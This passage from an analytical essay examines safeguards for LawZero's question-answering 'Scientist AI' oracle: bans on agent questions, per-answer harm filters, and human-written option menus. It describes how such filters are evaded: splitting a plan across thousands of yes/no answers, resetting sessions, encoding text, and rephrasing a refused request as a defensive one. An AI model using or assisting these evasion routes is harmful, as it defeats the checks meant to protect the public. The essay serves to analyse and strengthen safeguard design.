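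A narrower ban would reject questions whose answer is an agent's choice, such as "What would an expert chemist do in my position?", but allow those in which people's behaviour is only one of the causes, such as "Will this tax cut emissions?" This would keep most of the benefit, and a screening program could probably apply the distinction in ordinary cases. But neither version of the ban deals with open search. "Is there a procedure under 1,000 characters that turns these ingredients into LSD?" is a question about chemistry that mentions no agent, so only the filter for harmful answers could stop it.

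LawZero's later documents do not settle the matter. Bengio and colleagues state that the predictor can honestly predict agents, actions and their consequences. That describes the predictor's abilities rather than what users may ask. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published in July 2026, comes closest to clarifying this. In its example, a user enters a conditional statement that a certain set of steps will yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance of success at 55%. The guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to one of the harms the designers listed, so the system returns no prediction.

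The system treats the toxin question as a valid conditional and withholds the answer only because of the predicted harm. In the essay, LawZero does not mention a ban on questions about agents or say whether it has dropped the idea. If the essay describes the current plan, the rule about form now requires only that a statement be true or false, and protection against misuse depends on the harm filter.

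### Harm that builds up over many answers

A harm filter that judges one answer at a time is poorly suited to a plan split into 5,000 pieces. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that many individually acceptable answers could combine into a larger effect, so designers must separately check, or assume, that the whole series is safe.

Suppose a harmful event has a 0.1% chance of happening, and each yes/no answer raises its log-odds by 0.002, far below the guardrail threshold of 0.1 used in the earlier example. If the increases add up, 5,000 answers raise the log-odds by 10, which brings the chance of the event to about 96% without any single answer triggering the guardrail.

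One remedy the researchers mention is a running budget. If the system stopped answering once the total increase reached 0.5, this user would get 250 answers, or 50 characters of the plan. The researchers leave some variants, such as resetting the budget each session, to future work. Resetting would need care, because a user could open a new session every 50 characters and paste in the text found so far.

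The arithmetic may be too pessimistic. Each question in the loop contains the text found so far, so a guardrail that checks the questions could detect a recipe long before it was complete. But a determined user could disguise the text with a simple code. The safety case excludes questions designed to defeat the system, so it doesn't estimate how often such a user would succeed.

### Helping people who mean harm

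Menu questions raise a different problem, because the same answer can serve opposite purposes. A town engineer and a saboteur might both want to know how likely the lower streets are to flood if the barriers at the bridge fail during a storm.

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) begin *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* with an everyday example. They told Claude Opus 5.5 that they wanted to make a coworker unhappy and asked for strategies, and it declined. They then said they suspected a coworker of planning to do this to them and asked what strategies to expect, and it gave them a list with examples. Anyone who wanted to make a coworker unhappy could get the list by asking the second question.

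The researchers wanted to know whether a cleverer answer could help only the people who ask in good faith. They model the situation as a contest between a defender and an attacker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both have limited computing power, and an AI without that limit publishes advice that both can read. They prove that three conditions cannot all hold if the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender:

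- The AI always tells the defender enough to work out the best defence.
- In at least one contest, the attacker does not learn enough to work out the best attack.
- The advice is the same whoever reads it, with no secret key that only the defender holds.

This is because, in almost all contests of this type, anyone who has the best defence can find the best attack by solving a set of linear equations, which is comparatively easy. One of the paper's examples resembles the commander's problem. A defender divides guards of different strengths between two sites, and the attacker chooses which site to hit. If the guards can't be divided into two groups of equal total strength, the attacker should choose each site half the time. If they can, and the rules for ties slightly favour the defender at the right-hand site, the attacker should hit the left-hand site two thirds of the time. Working out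 whether an equal division exists may be very hard, but a published plan for the best defence reveals the answer.

Information that would help one player can also lose its benefit when it is public. In another of their games, two players each search one of two places for a treasure, and split it if both find it. Each gets half the treasure on average. If only one player, the defender, learns where it is, the defender's average rises to three quarters. If both learn, it returns to one half.

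These results apply less widely than the word "impossibility" suggests. They concern an AI that must give the fullest possible help in every contest, and Mattsson and colleagues also construct a game in which revealing part of the information helps the defender as much as possible without helping the attacker. The results also assume that the AI cannot tell who is reading, and licensed access would remove that assumption. Finally, they require an attacker, whereas a river does not respond to the town's plans, so publishing the figure for the basin gives little help to anyone with bad intentions.

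Without conditionals, a factual-only filter would stop a user from asking how to make the toxin or using the oracle to test a recipe. Once menu questions are allowed, someone with eight candidate recipes can have the oracle rank them, as the council does with its flood defences. A user with no idea where to start gains much less, because someone still has to write plausible recipes. The oracle therefore gives the most help to users who already have some expertise, and they may be the people a harm filter most needs to stop.

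### What a menu keeps and what it loses

| Protection | With a menu that people wrote | With open search |
|---|---|---|
| People supply the goal | Kept | Kept in form, but any flaw in the stated goal shapes the whole search |
| The oracle writes no plan | Kept | Lost |
| People can understand the options beforehand | Kept if the entries are specific | Lost |
| Later events test the forecast people acted on | Kept, for that action only | Kept only if people can tell what the plan was meant to do |
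| The oracle gives no help to harmful users | Lost, apart from what a harm filter stops | Lost to a greater degree |
| Good options do not go missing | Lost | Largely restored, along with options nobody wanted |

The most valuable remaining protection is probably the chance to understand the options beforehand. Before anyone consults the oracle, the council can ask its engineers what each project involves, hold a public meeting, and strike out any option that would flood the village. This makes the council less exposed to clever but unacceptable ideas, and lets it reject a project without having to justify turning down an attractive forecast. The advantage shrinks if the menu has thousands of entries, or if one of them is "carry out the consultant's programme".

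Checking the adopted branch is less useful than it sounds because it yields only one result in ten years. But a council that wrote the entry itself knows what it expected the basin to do, so if the basin fills too slowly in the first heavy storm, the engineers can see that something is wrong well before then.

The missing option is a problem that the filter itself creates. Suppose that buying out the houses nearest the river would give a 0.75 chance of avoiding serious flooding, but nobody put it on the list. Every figure in the table can be accurate, and someone following the best-branch rule will still choose the basin at 0.62. They couldn't tell from the table that an option was missing. An oracle allowed to recommend might have mentioned the buyout.

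This also gives considerable power to whoever writes the list. An official who wants the levee can list it with seven poor alternatives, so that even an impartial oracle's answers make it look best. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the questions people ask, and the interests behind them, shape real science, and they cite philosophers who think objectivity improves when researchers acknowledge this. A council might do so by publishing who drew up the menu and which options they rejected.

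A small amount of open search could help find responses missing from the list. The council could ask, "Is there a response outside this list, within our budget, that would give better than a 0.70 chance?", and receive only "yes" or "no". If the answer were "yes", the engineers would go back and look for that response. Ten such answers could narrow the 10¹⁵⁰⁵ possible texts by a factor of 1,024 at most, so people would still have to do nearly all the searching. Asking thousands of these questions would be dangerous, but the council can count how many it has asked.

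### Whether the filter is nearly empty

Critics can fairly say that the filter now protects against little, because anyone with a goal and a list of actions can turn factual answers into advice. A program can write the list, and the goal may be harmful. Defenders answer that the filter still excludes the most dangerous step, a powerful search through actions no person has considered, guided by a goal people may have stated badly.

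The two sides are mostly describing different rules. A rule that only requires questions to be factual excludes almost nothing, because it allows "Is there a plan that would achieve this?" and therefore the whole 5,000-question loop. To exclude the search, the council must also require every question to name an action from a list that people have written and read. With that addition, the defenders have the stronger argument, at least where the main worry is a strange or destructive plan rather than a malicious user.

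The added rule is easy to state, but nobody can enforce it by reading questions one at a time. A town clerk can confirm that eight named projects came from the engineers' report and that the council asked only about those eight. The operator of a public service sees just the conditional questions, and may be unable to tell whether a committee or a search program wrote them.
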